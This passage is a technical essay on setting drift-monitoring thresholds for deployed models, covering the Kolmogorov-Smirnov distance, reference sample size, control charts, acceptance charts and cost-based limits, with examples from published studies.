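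Broader groups, such as weekday daytime, weekday night and weekend, leave more data in each reference but match less closely. Matching removes only the average cycle. It doesn't reduce the correlation within a burst of similar questions after an outage or within one user's long session, so the limit still has to allow for that correlation.

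## What an uncertain reference distribution does to the threshold

D compares a window with a reference sample that only approximates the distribution the team regards as normal. This problem is general, and a reference of 60 scores is an extreme case. For a drift monitor, Phase I ends when the team fixes the reference and threshold, and everything after that is Phase II.

A small reference sample can differ from the in-control distribution by chance. Collecting more data reduces that error, but doesn't help if the data comes from the wrong traffic. A reference that was right at launch can also become outdated, for instance because the team has replaced the model.

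### A reference of limited size

If a share u of in-control scores fall below some point, the share in a window of n scores has variance u(1 − u)/n. The share in the reference has variance u(1 − u)/m, and the gap between the two has the sum of these variances. That is the same noise as a single sample of size

nm / (n + m)

would have against a perfectly known distribution. The false-alarm formula therefore still works with this number in place of n:

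P(D > d) ≈ 2 · exp(−2d² · nm/(n + m))

The table applies the formula to independent scores and windows of 83. At that window size, the 0.20 rule has an ARL0 of about 380 windows when the reference is perfect. The third column is one divided by the false-alarm rate, averaged over all the references a team might have drawn.

| Reference size m | False alarms per window at 0.20 | Implied ARL0 in windows | Limit for an average rate of 1 in 370 |
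|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0.26% | 380 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.28% | 360 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.43% | 230 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 55 | 0.24 |
| 83 | 7.2% | 14 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 12% | 8 | 0.31 |

A team that checks one window a day against a reference sample no bigger than the window gets a false alarm about every two weeks instead of about once a year. It takes around 5,700 reference scores to bring the average false-alarm rate within 10% of the ideal.

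The limits in the last column come from d = 1.82 · √(1/n + 1/m). Larger windows can't compensate for a small reference, because nm/(n + m) is always less than m. With 200 reference scores, a limit below 0.13 gives more than one false alarm in 370 windows on average, however large the windows are.

A team that finds its limit by simulation has to reproduce both sample sizes. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes monitoring AI agents by turning each written chain of reasoning into a vector. The monitor measures the angle between the average of 500 validated vectors, which serves as the reference, and the average of the latest 100. One way to set the limit is to split the 500 validated vectors in half many times and see how far apart the halves usually are, but this compares 250 vectors with 250 instead of 500 with 100. In the paper's simulation, with synthetic vectors,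 a limit set this way at a nominal 5% flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents that had not drifted.

The two halves differ less than the samples in the real comparison do. The variance of their difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, while in the real comparison it is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. With 128-dimensional vectors, the noise adds up over so many components that the measured distance stays close to its average, so a 50% larger variance puts nearly every healthy agent over the limit. The same mistake would affect the KS distance less, raising its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 17% by the formula above.

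Narayanan and Nagaraj's remedy is a matched bootstrap. It draws 500 vectors with replacement from the validated set, independently draws another 100, records the distance between the two averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The limit for a 5% false-alarm rate is the distance that 5% of the repetitions exceed. With that limit, all ten agents that had not drifted stayed at 60 to 90% of their thresholds. The monitor still flagged all seven that had drifted, though the injected drift was large and therefore easy to detect.

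### One reference, many windows

Teams draw one reference and compare every window with it, so any error in the reference affects every comparison. The implied ARL0s in the table would be true average run lengths if the team drew a new reference for every window instead.

Suppose one team's reference happens to give a false alarm in 1% of windows, and another team's in 0.1%. Their ARL0s are 100 and 1,000 windows, with a mean of 550. Averaging the false alarm rates instead gives 0.55%, which implies an ARL0 of 182 windows, not close to either team's actual value.

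Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, found this effect in three-sigma charts. The usual advice was to estimate the limits from 20 to 30 samples of five observations. With 30 samples, the chance of a false alarm is 0.378% per point instead of 0.27%, which suggests an ARL0 of about 265. But in simulation the average run length was 403, longer than the 370 of a chart with perfect limits. The standard deviation of the run lengths was 563, when it should have been about equal to the mean. A few very long runs had raised the average, which obscured a larger number of very short ones.

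For charts of single observations, Quesenberry recommended estimating the limits from at least 300 observations, and found that it took about 2,000 for the charts to behave essentially like ones with known limits. With 100 observations, the average run length, or mean time to a false alarm, was 574, with a standard deviation of 1,218. A team that checked only whether this average was long enough would wrongly conclude that a poor reference had improved its chart.

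Later work therefore looks at the conditional ARL, the average run length given a team's particular Phase I sample. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters*, calculated how much it varies between users when every chart is designed for an ARL0 of 200. For Shewhart charts set up from 50 single observations, the conditional ARL had a standard deviation of 1,362. With 100 groups of five, the standard deviation was still 66, a third of the intended ARL0. Summarizing earlier results, Faraz writes in *An exact method for designing Shewhart and S2 control charts* that reaching the desired ARL0 takes an unrealistically large amount of Phase I data.

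Zwetsloot and Woodall found that the performance of CUSUM charts varies less than that of Shewhart charts. A Shewhart chart's conditional ARL depends almost entirely on the error in the estimated standard deviation. A CUSUM is also sensitive to error in the estimated mean, because a wrong baseline affects the chart in the same way as a real shift.

Sampling error in the reference affects the 0.20 rule even though its limit is fixed, because D is calculated from the reference scores. With 200 reference scores, the share below the true in-control median has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If that share is 54% by chance, the window's share below the same point has to fall only to 34% to produce a gap of 0.20, rather than to 30% as it would against a perfect reference.

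For windows of 83, the chance that the gap at the median exceeds 0.20 is about 1 in 1,500 for a typical reference. It is below about 1 in 3,500 for the best tenth of references and above about 1 in 200 for the worst tenth. The average over all references is about 1 in 460, and nearly four in five references have a lower chance than that. These figures cover only the median, but a gap at any score can push D over 0.20, so actual false alarms are more frequent. Their rate also varies from reference to reference.

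Swapping the two sample sizes makes the effect extreme. Windows of 1,000 with a reference of 83 have the same average false-alarm rate, 0.43%, as windows of 83 with a reference of 1,000. But large windows have little sampling noise, so nearly all the error comes from the reference. About one reference in 380 is more than 0.20 away from the in-control distribution, and a team that draws one gets alarms from most of its windows. A few more teams have references just inside that limit and get frequent alarms, while almost all the others get none.

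*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) shows the same pattern in a CUSUM fairness monitor. The monitor was tested on synthetic patients for 16 diseases, in windows of 1,200 patients. It tracked the gap in a risk model's error rates between patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid and those with commercial insurance. It estimated the normal gap and its standard deviation from eight baseline windows, then set the threshold at a multiple of that standard deviation, with a minimum of 0.15. Three random seeds per disease gave 48 runs at each multiple.

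| Multiple of the standard deviation | Injected shifts detected | False alarms | ARL0 in windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 11 | 52 |

At a multiple of six, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The ARL0 of 21 is a pooled figure, 576 in-control windows divided by 27 alarms, and no single seed had an ARL0 close to it. The seed with the alarms had one per seven windows, while the other two had none in a combined 384 windows.

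Eight windows are too few to estimate this chart's baseline. The gap had a standard deviation of about 0.05 from window to window, so the average of eight has a standard error of about 0.018, while the CUSUM's allowance was 0.005. If the estimated baseline is too low by one standard error, the sum climbs by about 0.013 per window even when nothing has changed, and reaches the average threshold of 0.31 in about 24 windows. If the estimate is too low by two standard errors, it gets there in about ten.

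Roy and colleagues recommend no default multiple. They conclude that a principled choice requires setting a target ARL0 in advance, calibrating it on data from the population where the model is used, and recalibrating when that population changes. Their data are synthetic, so the run lengths apply only to their generator, but the objection to a universal threshold doesn't depend on those numbers.

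### Raising the limit to guarantee an ARL0

One response is to adjust the threshold until the run length, averaged over all possible references, equals the target. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) shows that this makes the problem slightly worse. A few references give very long runs, which inflate the average, so the adjustment lowers the threshold and more teams end up with short runs.

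They propose instead to guarantee, with a stated probability, that the ARL0 is at least the target for the reference the team actually has. To set the threshold, a computer does the following:

1. Estimate the in-control distribution from the reference sample.
2. Draw an artificial reference of the same size from that estimate.
3. Calculate the threshold that a team with only the artificial reference would choose, and the threshold it would really need. The second calculation is possible because the computer knows the distribution from which it drew.
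4. Repeat this many times, and raise the real threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the repetitions.

Gandy and Kvaløy simulated CUSUM charts with a target ARL0 of 100, estimating the mean and standard deviation from 50 observations. Without their adjustment, only about half the charts reached 100, and more than 20% had an ARL0 below 50. With it, about 90% reached 100, and detecting a real shift took only slightly longer. When the data were strongly skewed, a version that assumed a normal distribution did not meet its guarantee, while one that resampled the data directly did well, particularly with 500 observations. They are more cautious about direct resampling for Shewhart charts, whose false-alarm rate depends on the far tails, where a small sample has almost no data.

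The KS distance makes this adjustment easier. For independent, continuous data its noise depends only on n and m, so a team can run the procedure on uniform random numbers and needn't estimate a distribution at all. There is also a simple safe limit that requires no simulation. The distance between a window and the reference can't exceed the window's distance from the true in-control distribution plus the reference's distance from it. Massart's inequality bounds each part, and a limit of

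d = 1.82/√n + 1.22/√m

therefore gives an ARL0 of at least 370 windows for at least 90% of references.

With windows of 83 scores, that limit is 0.24 for a reference of 1,000 scores and 0.29 for one of 200. Keeping the limit at 0.20 would require windows of 127 with the larger reference and 257 with the smaller one. The formula is conservative because the two errors rarely add up in the worst possible way, so a simulated limit would be lower. It also assumes independent scores. If the scores are correlated, n and m have to be effective sample sizes, and the effective size of a reference collected over a few busy days may be far smaller than the number of scores in it.

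### When the reference is also the training data

Machine-learning teams often have to use one dataset both to fit the model and to define normal behaviour. This creates a bias on top of the sampling noise, because a model fits its own training data better than new data. If the team monitors the model's error or confidence, a reference made from training data can differ from live data on the first day.

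Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, address this problem for concept drift, a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Their chart tracks an exponentially weighted average of the gradient of the model's log-likelihood at each new observation. This gradient is the direction in which the observation would move the model's parameters. The gradients average out to zero over the training data, but if the relation changes, they start to point one way and the weighted average moves away from zero.

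An earlier method split the data, fitted the model on one half and set the limit from the other. In Wu and Apley's example, with 2,000 observations and a target of one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the method's false alarm rate rose above 60 per 1,000. The limit should be exceeded by one in 1,000 observations, and the second half had only 1,000 observations from which to estimate it. Wu and Apley say 10,000 or more are needed.

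Their own method uses all the data for both purposes. An outer loop resamples the training data and refits the model, and the roughly 37% of observations left out of each resample stand in for future data. An inner loop draws artificial streams from these observations and records the chart's value at each point in time. The limit at each point is the value that one in 1,000 of all the streams exceeds. Because the left-out observations are few, they make the chart look noisier than it is, and the limit comes out far too high without a correction. With the correction, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the target over 50 repetitions.

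The method controls the average false-alarm rate at each observation. It doesn't control the ARL0, which Wu and Apley say would take too much computation, and it gives no guarantee for a particular training sample. It also needs the true outcomes, so the lender who waits a year to see who repays couldn't use it until then. A team that monitors only inputs or scores can still adopt the main idea, which is to build the reference from data that the model was not trained on.

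### References that don't match the traffic

A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. If the reference comes from a different mix of users or requests than the live data, D approaches the true distance between the two mixes as the samples grow. If that distance exceeds 0.20, larger windows trigger the alarm more reliably.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied a monitor that closely resembles the 0.20 rule. It tracks the scores of a safety classifier, a model that rates prompts for harmfulness before a language model answers them. Leong used the KS distance to compare a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference of the same size. To set each limit, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without shift, recorded the largest distance in each, and took the 97th percentile of those maxima. This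 method accounts for the overlap between successive windows and aims for a false alarm in about 3% of streams.

The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each run had 500 harmless prompts, then 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased attacks or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a paired stream with no shift. With windows of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

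The shifts were constructed and large. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so the monitor was detecting a sudden change in the kind of traffic. The experiment doesn't show whether it would detect a classifier becoming less accurate. All 800 streams eventually raised an alarm. The failed runs were due to false alarms, either before the shift or on the paired stream.

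False-alarm rates on the streams without a shift ranged from 2.0% for one classifier to 9.5% for another. Leong did not find out why, but the small number of calibration streams could account for it. The 97th percentile of 50 values lies between the second and third highest, and a limit set there can easily have a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 11%. The calibration streams also shared prompts with the test streams, so the rates aren't an independent check. If 9.5% of 500-prompt streams contain a false alarm, the ARL0 is at most about 5,000 prompts, which a busy service could process in minutes.

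For one classifier, Leong then replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including general conversation, code and creative writing. With the old limit, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main source of the problem. Before the test, Leong removed the 62% of creative prompts that the classifier had wrongly scored as unsafe, so unfiltered traffic might have produced even more alarms.

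One of Leong's side experiments used a window of 100 scores and found a calibrated limit of 0.292 with a reference of 100 scores and 0.187 with a reference of 500. For the same classifier, a fixed limit of 0.20 would have been much too low with the smaller reference and slightly too high with the larger one. The two-sample formula predicts a smaller difference, of about 30%. The rest may come from noise in the calibration, or from drawing the test windows from the same 500 scores that made up the reference.

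The size of the reference also affected detection. When 30% of the traffic gradually became harmful, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with the small reference and in all 10 with the larger one. A change in 30% of the traffic can produce a true distance of at most 0.30, so a limit of 0.292 leaves almost no margin for detecting it.

We should be careful about calling an alarm false when the reference doesn't match the data being tested. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, simulated a system whose own decisions affect which situations it meets next, under three levels of demand. They built the drift detector's reference at the middle level, then ran the detector on 45 batches of data from a system with no faults. It raised an alarm on 29 batches: all 15 from the low level and 14 of the 15 from the high level. None of the 15 batches from the middle level caused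 an alarm.

The detector correctly identified a change in the data, although the 29 alarms together look like a false-alarm rate of 64%. A system can be fault-free without matching the reference, so a false-alarm rate means little without a description of the data counted as normal. Zhu and Chang recommend treating an alarm as a reason to rebuild the reference, not as evidence of a fault. They didn't test whether rebuilding helps, because the simulation rebuilt the reference from the original data.

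A rule that calls for retraining whenever D passes 0.20 makes the inference they warn against. In their simulation, it could have triggered retraining of a healthy system every time demand rose or fell. Rebuilding the reference after every alarm is also risky, because a harmful change would become part of the reference as soon as the monitor detected it. Someone has to find out what changed before choosing between retraining the system and rebuilding the reference.

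Some mismatches are predictable. If creative writing grows from 15% of an assistant's requests to 25%, with every type of request scored as before, the true distance can rise by up to 0.10. The team can keep a separate reference for each type of request, or reweight a combined reference to match the current mix. Both effectively leave less reference data to compare against, because each separate reference contains fewer scores, and reweighting a type that was rare at launch gives a few old scores a lot of weight.

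### Frozen and rolling references

A frozen reference stays as it was at launch, while a rolling one is rebuilt from recent data, such as the previous 30 days. Many drift detectors use some form of rolling reference, including the Page-Hinkley test with a running average.

Suppose the customer-service assistant's average score falls steadily by one point a month, which is a tenth of a standard deviation. Against a frozen reference, the true KS distance grows by about 0.04 a month and reaches 0.20 after five months. A rolling reference that covers the previous 30 days is centred about half a month back, so a new day's scores are only 0.05 standard deviations below it, and the true distance stays at about 0.02. After a year, the average has dropped from 70 to 58 and the true distance from the launch distribution is 0.45, but a comparison with the rolling reference would have come near 0.20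 only by chance.

The same reference has a different effect on a sudden change. If the average drops by half a standard deviation overnight, the true distance is 0.20 on the first day. As new scores replace the old ones in the reference, the distance shrinks in proportion, to 0.10 after 15 days and zero after 30. The monitor has perhaps a week or two to detect the drop. After that, the readings return to normal although the assistant hasn't improved, and anyone watching the graph might think it had.

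Rolling references also have advantages. An unlucky frozen sample affects a team's false-alarm rate for as long as the team keeps it, while a rolling reference is regularly replaced, so the effects of unlucky samples average out over time. A rolling reference also adapts to harmless changes, such as customers asking about a new product, that would otherwise trigger the 0.20 rule in every later window. Leong recommends rolling references for long deployments for this reason, but reports no experiment comparing them with frozen references under gradual harmless drift.

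The choice between a frozen and a rolling reference depends on what the alarm is for. If 0.20 is a tolerance limit on departures from the behaviour that the team examined and approved, the reference has to be frozen, since the team hasn't approved whatever the system does later. If the aim is to notice sudden breaks, a rolling reference is reasonable, with a limit calculated for its size and for the correlation between neighbouring days. A team can run both, dividing the false-alarm rate it accepts between them. It can also update the frozen reference at intervals, adding only data that someone has checked. This also increases m, which reduces the false alarms due to a small sample.

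### After a model update

Retraining or replacing a model changes its outputs even if the traffic stays the same, so the old output reference no longer applies. The input reference may still apply after a replacement, but after retraining on recent data, the team should compare new inputs with that data. An outside supplier can also change a model without any action by the team that uses it. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its underlying model version changes, discard the reference and the stored production data, and rebuild the reference and the limit before the agent resumes work. They treat a change to the agent's instructions the same way.

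If the assistant produces 83 graded responses a day and restarts its reference after an update, the new reference has 83 scores after one day and about 1,000 after 12. Under a fixed limit of 0.20, the chance of a false alarm in the next window would be 7% after the first day and still 0.43% after the twelfth. A limit set by the two-sample formula would start at 0.28 and fall to 0.21 over the same period. Quesenberry had earlier designed Q-charts for the same situation in factories. They start from the third measurement and have a known false-alarm rate even though the process's mean and standard deviation are not yet known.

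Restarting also hides any fault that the update itself introduced. If the new version is worse from its first response, its bad answers become the reference, and later windows match them. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require a new reference to cover the agent's documented tasks, including unusual and adversarial inputs, and to keep its spread below a ceiling. For the highest-risk agents it needs at least 500 examples. People must also have read at least a tenth of the examples and judged the reasoning acceptable.

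## Whether a KS distance of 0.20 is a reason to retrain or re-audit

If the reference sample is sound and the false-alarm rate is known, an alarm is good evidence that the data have changed. But many changes do no harm, so an alarm alone is not a reason to replace a model or repeat an evaluation. Shewhart's specification limits depended on what a part, such as a shaft, has to do. The 0.20 rule is easier to defend as a specification limit than as a control limit.

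### The case for a fixed number

A control limit shrinks as the window grows, until it flags changes too small to matter. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from retail sales forecasts. With 332,000 forecasts in each sample, any KS distance above 0.0033 is significant at the 5% level. For the customer-service assistant, that would be a drop in the average score from 70 to 69.9. A fixed limit of 0.20 ignores such a change however much data the team collects.

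The control-chart specialists Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) share this concern. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, they say that nearly all research on Phase II charts assumes a chart should detect a change of any size as quickly as possible. They consider this assumption wrong for a growing number of applications and want practitioners to decide which changes matter in practice.

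A fixed number is also easy to check. An outside auditor with both samples can recompute D in seconds, while checking a simulated limit means going through someone else's code and assumptions. And a team that wrote the number down before deployment can't quietly raise it after an inconvenient alarm.

This last advantage is smaller than it looks, because the team still controls the window size. Going from 50 to 100 responses per window makes false alarms about 55 times rarer without changing the 0.20 threshold. The team could also pool several customer groups or pick a different reference. To keep itself from adjusting the test later, it has to fix all of these choices in advance, and it could then just as easily fix a threshold formula such as 1.82/√n.

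The strongest argument for a fixed limit is therefore that some changes are too small to matter. Control-chart theory has a method for handling them.

### Acceptance control charts

R. A. Freund described the acceptance control chart in 1957. It is designed to raise an alarm only when a process has moved too far from its target to be acceptable. ISO's standard for these charts, *Control charts* (2020), gives the example of a die that cuts machine parts. The process level shifts slightly with each batch of metal because the hardness varies, and the die also wears down. The engineer wants an alarm when the die needs repair, not at every new batch. Trying to remove such small shifts can waste money and encourage people to tamper with a process that works.

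The design starts with two levels. The acceptable process level is the largest drift the chart should almost always accept, and the rejectable process level is the smallest drift it should almost always reject. Either decision is tolerable in the indifference zone between them. The engineer also chooses α, the risk of rejecting a process at the acceptable level, and β, the risk of accepting one at the rejectable level.

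These choices determine the sample size and the alarm line. If z_α and z_β are the matching points of the normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of a single observation, the sample size n has to satisfy

(z_α + z_β) · σ/√n = distance between the two levels

Suppose an answer from the assistant that scores below 45 is bad enough to lose a customer. At launch, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, about 0.6% of answers are that bad. The company decides that 1% is acceptable and 2.5% is not. If the spread stays the same, the mean is 68.3 when 1% of answers are bad and 64.6 when 2.5% are. With both risks at 5%, the team needs windows of 81 independent responses and should raise an alarm when a window's average is below 66.4. As long as the assistant's mean stays at 70, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 1,500 windows.

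The acceptable level is a true KS distance of 0.07 from the launch distribution, and the rejectable level is 0.21. So this company could justify treating a distance of about 0.20 as unacceptable. But if it lost customers only over answers below 40, the same percentages would put the rejectable level at 0.40.

The example also shows a problem with using 0.20 both as the tolerance and as the alarm line. The alarm line of 66.4 corresponds to a true distance of 0.14, well inside the rejectable level. If the team put the line at the rejectable level itself, a process that had become unacceptable would pass about half the time. If 0.20 were instead the most that the team was happy to accept, the line would have to be higher, or a process at that level would keep causing alarms. (A line for measured KS distances would also have to allow for the upward push that noise gives to D.)

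A team can also build tolerance into a CUSUM. The statisticians Woodall and Faltin showed how in 2019, and *Optimized control charts using indifference regions* develops the idea. Let δ0 be the largest shift the team tolerates and δ1 the smallest it wants to detect quickly, both in standard deviations. The team sets the allowance k to (δ0 + δ1)/2 and chooses the threshold h so that the chart has the chosen ARL0 when the process has shifted by δ0, instead of when it is on target.

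This tolerance slows detection. Suppose the team accepts a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation and wants to catch a drop of half a standard deviation. If the chart is set to average 32,000 responses between alarms at the tolerated level, k is 0.375 and h is 26.5. The chart then takes about 190 responses to detect the larger drop, compared with 58 for a CUSUM with no tolerated drop. But it would run for billions of responses without an alarm if the scores never moved.

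Control-chart theory therefore supports ignoring small changes, but it bases the tolerance on how they affect the product. ISO comes closest to allowing a conventional number. It lets the engineer declare the edge of a narrow band acceptable when experience shows that the shifts not worth fixing stay within that band. That experience has to be with the process in question, and a software library's default can't supply it.

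An acceptance chart doesn't replace a control chart either. According to an article in Quality Digest, acceptance and control are independent questions, since a process can be stable and still make bad products, or be unstable and still meet its specifications. In drift monitoring, an assistant that was never good enough can still match its own reference perfectly.

### Evidence linking distance to performance

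If 0.20 were a good general tolerance, systems would usually perform acceptably below it and poorly above it. Few studies measure both KS distance and performance, and those that do find very different relationships between them.

Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, studied an AI agent that controls traffic lights. They trained it in a simulator of a junction in Orem, Utah, using real traffic counts from 7 to 8 a.m. on a day in March, and tested it on other hours of the same day. The KS distance compares how vehicles divide among eight groups of movements, such as turning left or going straight.

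| Hour | Distance from training hour | Share of vehicles that got through | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training) | 0 | 98% | 74 seconds |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 seconds |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 seconds |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 seconds |

The number of vehicles also changed from hour to hour, so the table can't show the effect of the KS distance alone. The last two rows have almost the same KS distance, but travel time is twice as long in the last row.

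Tonguz and Taschin separated the effects of traffic volume and KS distance by simulating 91 combinations of the two. On average, each increase of 0.02 in KS distance lengthened travel time by 42%, and each additional 500 vehicles an hour lengthened it by 76%. They suggest that a transport department could stop using the agent at a KS distance of 0.04, a fifth of the 0.20 limit, by which point travel time has roughly doubled.

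The comparison is indirect because their formula takes the largest difference in any single category's share, as Amazon's bias metric does, while the usual KS distance is the largest gap between cumulative distributions. Depending on the order of the categories, the KS distance for the same change in traffic can be larger or smaller than their figure.

The paper is also inconsistent about its scale. Its description of the 91 simulations lists distances from 0 to 0.6, apparently in steps of 0.1, while the discussion uses steps of 0.02. If the 42% belonged to a step of 0.1, travel time would double at 0.20, which would support the rule. But the smaller step fits better with the appendix, where the shares differ by 12% in total after the first step. A gap of 0.1 in one category would make the total at least 20%, because the other categories together have to change by the same amount in the opposite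 direction.

This evidence also doesn't show that retraining would help. The agent did worse when traffic changed, but the experiments didn't include an agent trained on the new traffic. Some of the delay may come from traffic patterns that are harder for any controller, and retraining wouldn't remove that delay.

In contrast, Eck and colleagues found significant drift without a matching change in error when they monitored sales forecasting models on three retail datasets during March 2022. In one dataset, the distribution of predicted sales had moved by a KS distance of 0.065 after 13 days, with a p-value near zero, while the forecast error stayed stable. The KS tests on the other two datasets were also highly significant, but none of the changes detected in the three datasets mattered in practice.

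In this case, a limit of 0.20 would have correctly raised no alarm at the distance of 0.065 that a significance test flagged. But the study lasted a few weeks and performance never got worse, so it can't show what distance would have preceded a real failure. Taken at face value, the two studies suggest that a distance of about 0.065 is past the stopping point for the traffic agent but well within tolerance for the sales forecasts.

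A longer medical study found that the same drift can worsen a model's performance on one task and improve it on another. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) followed an AI model that looks for nine findings in chest X-rays, using about 90,000 examinations taken at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. The study's drift score combines changes in the images, the model's outputs and the accompanying records, using distance measures other than KS. The score rose sharply when the COVID-19 pandemic began and stayed high.

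Merkow and colleagues also tracked how well the model ranked patients with each finding above patients without it. For enlarged hearts, the model's performance stayed within the normal range in 71% of windows when the drift score was low. That share fell to 5% when the score was high, because performance had dropped. For lung opacity, the share fell from 83% to 10%, but because performance had improved. For fluid in the lungs, the share hardly changed. They call a high drift score a "sensitive but not specific" indicator of a change in performance.

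One easily found cause of the trouble with enlarged hearts was a rise in the share of X-rays taken from front to back, from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks larger in those images. For a variable with two values, the KS distance is the change in the share, so here it was a little over 0.20. A 0.20 rule applied to that variable would have caught a change that mattered, but the same rule would also raise an alarm for a harmless switch of 21% of patients to a new appointment system.

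### Rare failures and hidden groups

The rule's clearest weakness is that more than one output in five must change before the true KS distance can exceed 0.20. If a share ε of outputs moves from the old distribution function F to another one, G, the gap between the old and new distribution functions is ε · (G − F), which is never larger than ε in size.

For many AI systems, someone should act long before the KS distance reaches 0.20. Suppose the share of an AI assistant's answers that give dangerous advice rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. A team that grades 1,000 answers a day would then find about 20 dangerous ones instead of one, but the KS distance would rise by at most 0.019. Even a properly calculated control limit would only be that low with windows of about 9,000 answers, so a team that worries about such failures has to count them directly.

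The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a new version of the automatic grader scores every answer five points higher, the KS distance is 0.20 even though the assistant hasn't changed.

D does put a ceiling on harm under one condition. Suppose the loss from an answer depends only on its score, and falls steadily from L for the worst possible score to zero for the best. Then the average loss can't rise by more than

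D · L

This follows from integration by parts. To get the change in the average loss, multiply each small drop in the loss by the gap between the two distribution functions at that point, then add up the results. The gap is never larger than D and the drops add up to L, so the change is at most D times L.

A team can use the ceiling to derive a KS limit from consequences, but the ceiling is usually too loose to justify 0.20. If the worst answer costs the company $100, a distance of 0.20 guarantees only that the average loss has risen by no more than $20 per answer. That doesn't protect a company that normally loses $1 per answer. To guarantee a rise of no more than 50 cents, the limit would have to be 0.005. The actual increase will usually be well below the ceiling, but a team can't know that from D alone.

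Harm can also be concentrated in one group of people. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) simulates a fraud model that declines suspicious card payments. After retraining, the model starts to rely on a feature that is unrelated to fraud but is a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. The feature is present in 30% of payments. As banks commonly do after retraining, the simulation adjusts the cut-off to keep the total share of declined payments at 12.5%.

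The total therefore looks normal, and fraud losses barely change. But the share of legitimate payments that the model declines rises from 11% to 25% in the marked group and falls to 5% in the other. Aldridge and Krawciw didn't use the KS distance, but their formulas are enough to calculate it. It is only about 0.05 for all fraud scores together, but about 0.21 in the marked group and about 0.15 in the other.

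A team that applied the 0.20 rule to all payments would miss this change. A team that thought to check the marked group separately would barely catch it, provided the windows were large enough. Retraining also caused the harm in this simulation, so a rule that triggers retraining automatically would be a poor safeguard against it.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Instead of starting from a distance, a team can ask how often it can afford a false alarm. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that most research evaluates charts with an ARL0 of 200 or 370, and say that the choice should depend on the application and on the costs of false and missed alarms. A simple model shows how. It uses five quantities:

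- A is the ARL0, here the average number of responses between false alarms.
- C_F is the cost of acting on a false alarm.
- λ is the rate at which harmful drifts begin, per response.
- C_D is the extra cost per response while a harmful drift goes undetected.
- I is the information each response carries about the drift, measured by the KL divergence.

By the delay law for the CUSUM, the average detection delay is about ln(A)/I responses. The long-run cost per response is then

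C_F/A + λ · C_D · ln(A)/I

The first term is the cost of false alarms, which falls as A rises. The second is the cost of slow detection, which grows. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives −C_F/A² + λC_D/(I·A) = 0, and so

A = C_F · I / (λ · C_D)

A longer ARL0 is better when false alarms are expensive or the drift is easy to detect, and a shorter one is better when drifts are frequent or harmful.

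Suppose the team grades 250 responses a day, one in every hundred the assistant gives. It wants to detect a drop of half a standard deviation, for which I is 0.125. Such a drop happens about once in 20,000 graded responses, or every 80 days. While it lasts, each customer costs the company an extra 50 cents on average, or $50 per graded response. A limited re-audit costs $1,000 and retraining costs $10,000.

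| Action | Best ARL0 | CUSUM detection delay | KS limit with that ARL0, daily windows of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-audit ($1,000) | 50,000 responses, or 200 days | 87 responses | 0.11 |
| Retraining ($10,000) | 500,000 responses, or 5½ years | 105 responses | 0.13 |

The best ARL0s differ tenfold because the costs do. A single threshold for both actions would produce too many needless retrainings or too few audits. Neither KS limit is 0.20, although they would be 0.21 and 0.24 with windows of 83 responses. The KS limits are only a starting point because the formula assumes the shorter delay of a CUSUM. All the limits also assume independent responses and a large reference sample.

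The costs and the rate of drift in such a calculation are guesses, and the rate of drift is often the least certain, but the result doesn't have to be exact. If the team in the example set its ARL0 for re-audits ten times too high, its total cost would rise by about 12%, compared with 57% if it set the ARL0 ten times too low. With a CUSUM, it is safer to err on the side of fewer false alarms, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of A.

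Raising the limit weakens detection more in other monitors. In their fraud simulation, Aldridge and Krawciw set the limit at a multiple of the standard deviation of their drift statistic over the latest 20 batches of 1,000 payments. Raising the limit from three standard deviations to four increased the average delay from 18 to 35 batches, and at five the monitor missed one drift in five. They chose three for the fraud model because unfair declines could break lending laws. For a trading model, where a false alarm leads only to an expensive review, they chose four. Both simulations use synthetic data, so the delays won't carry over to a real bank, but a bank can still base its limit on the consequences of missed drift and false alarms.

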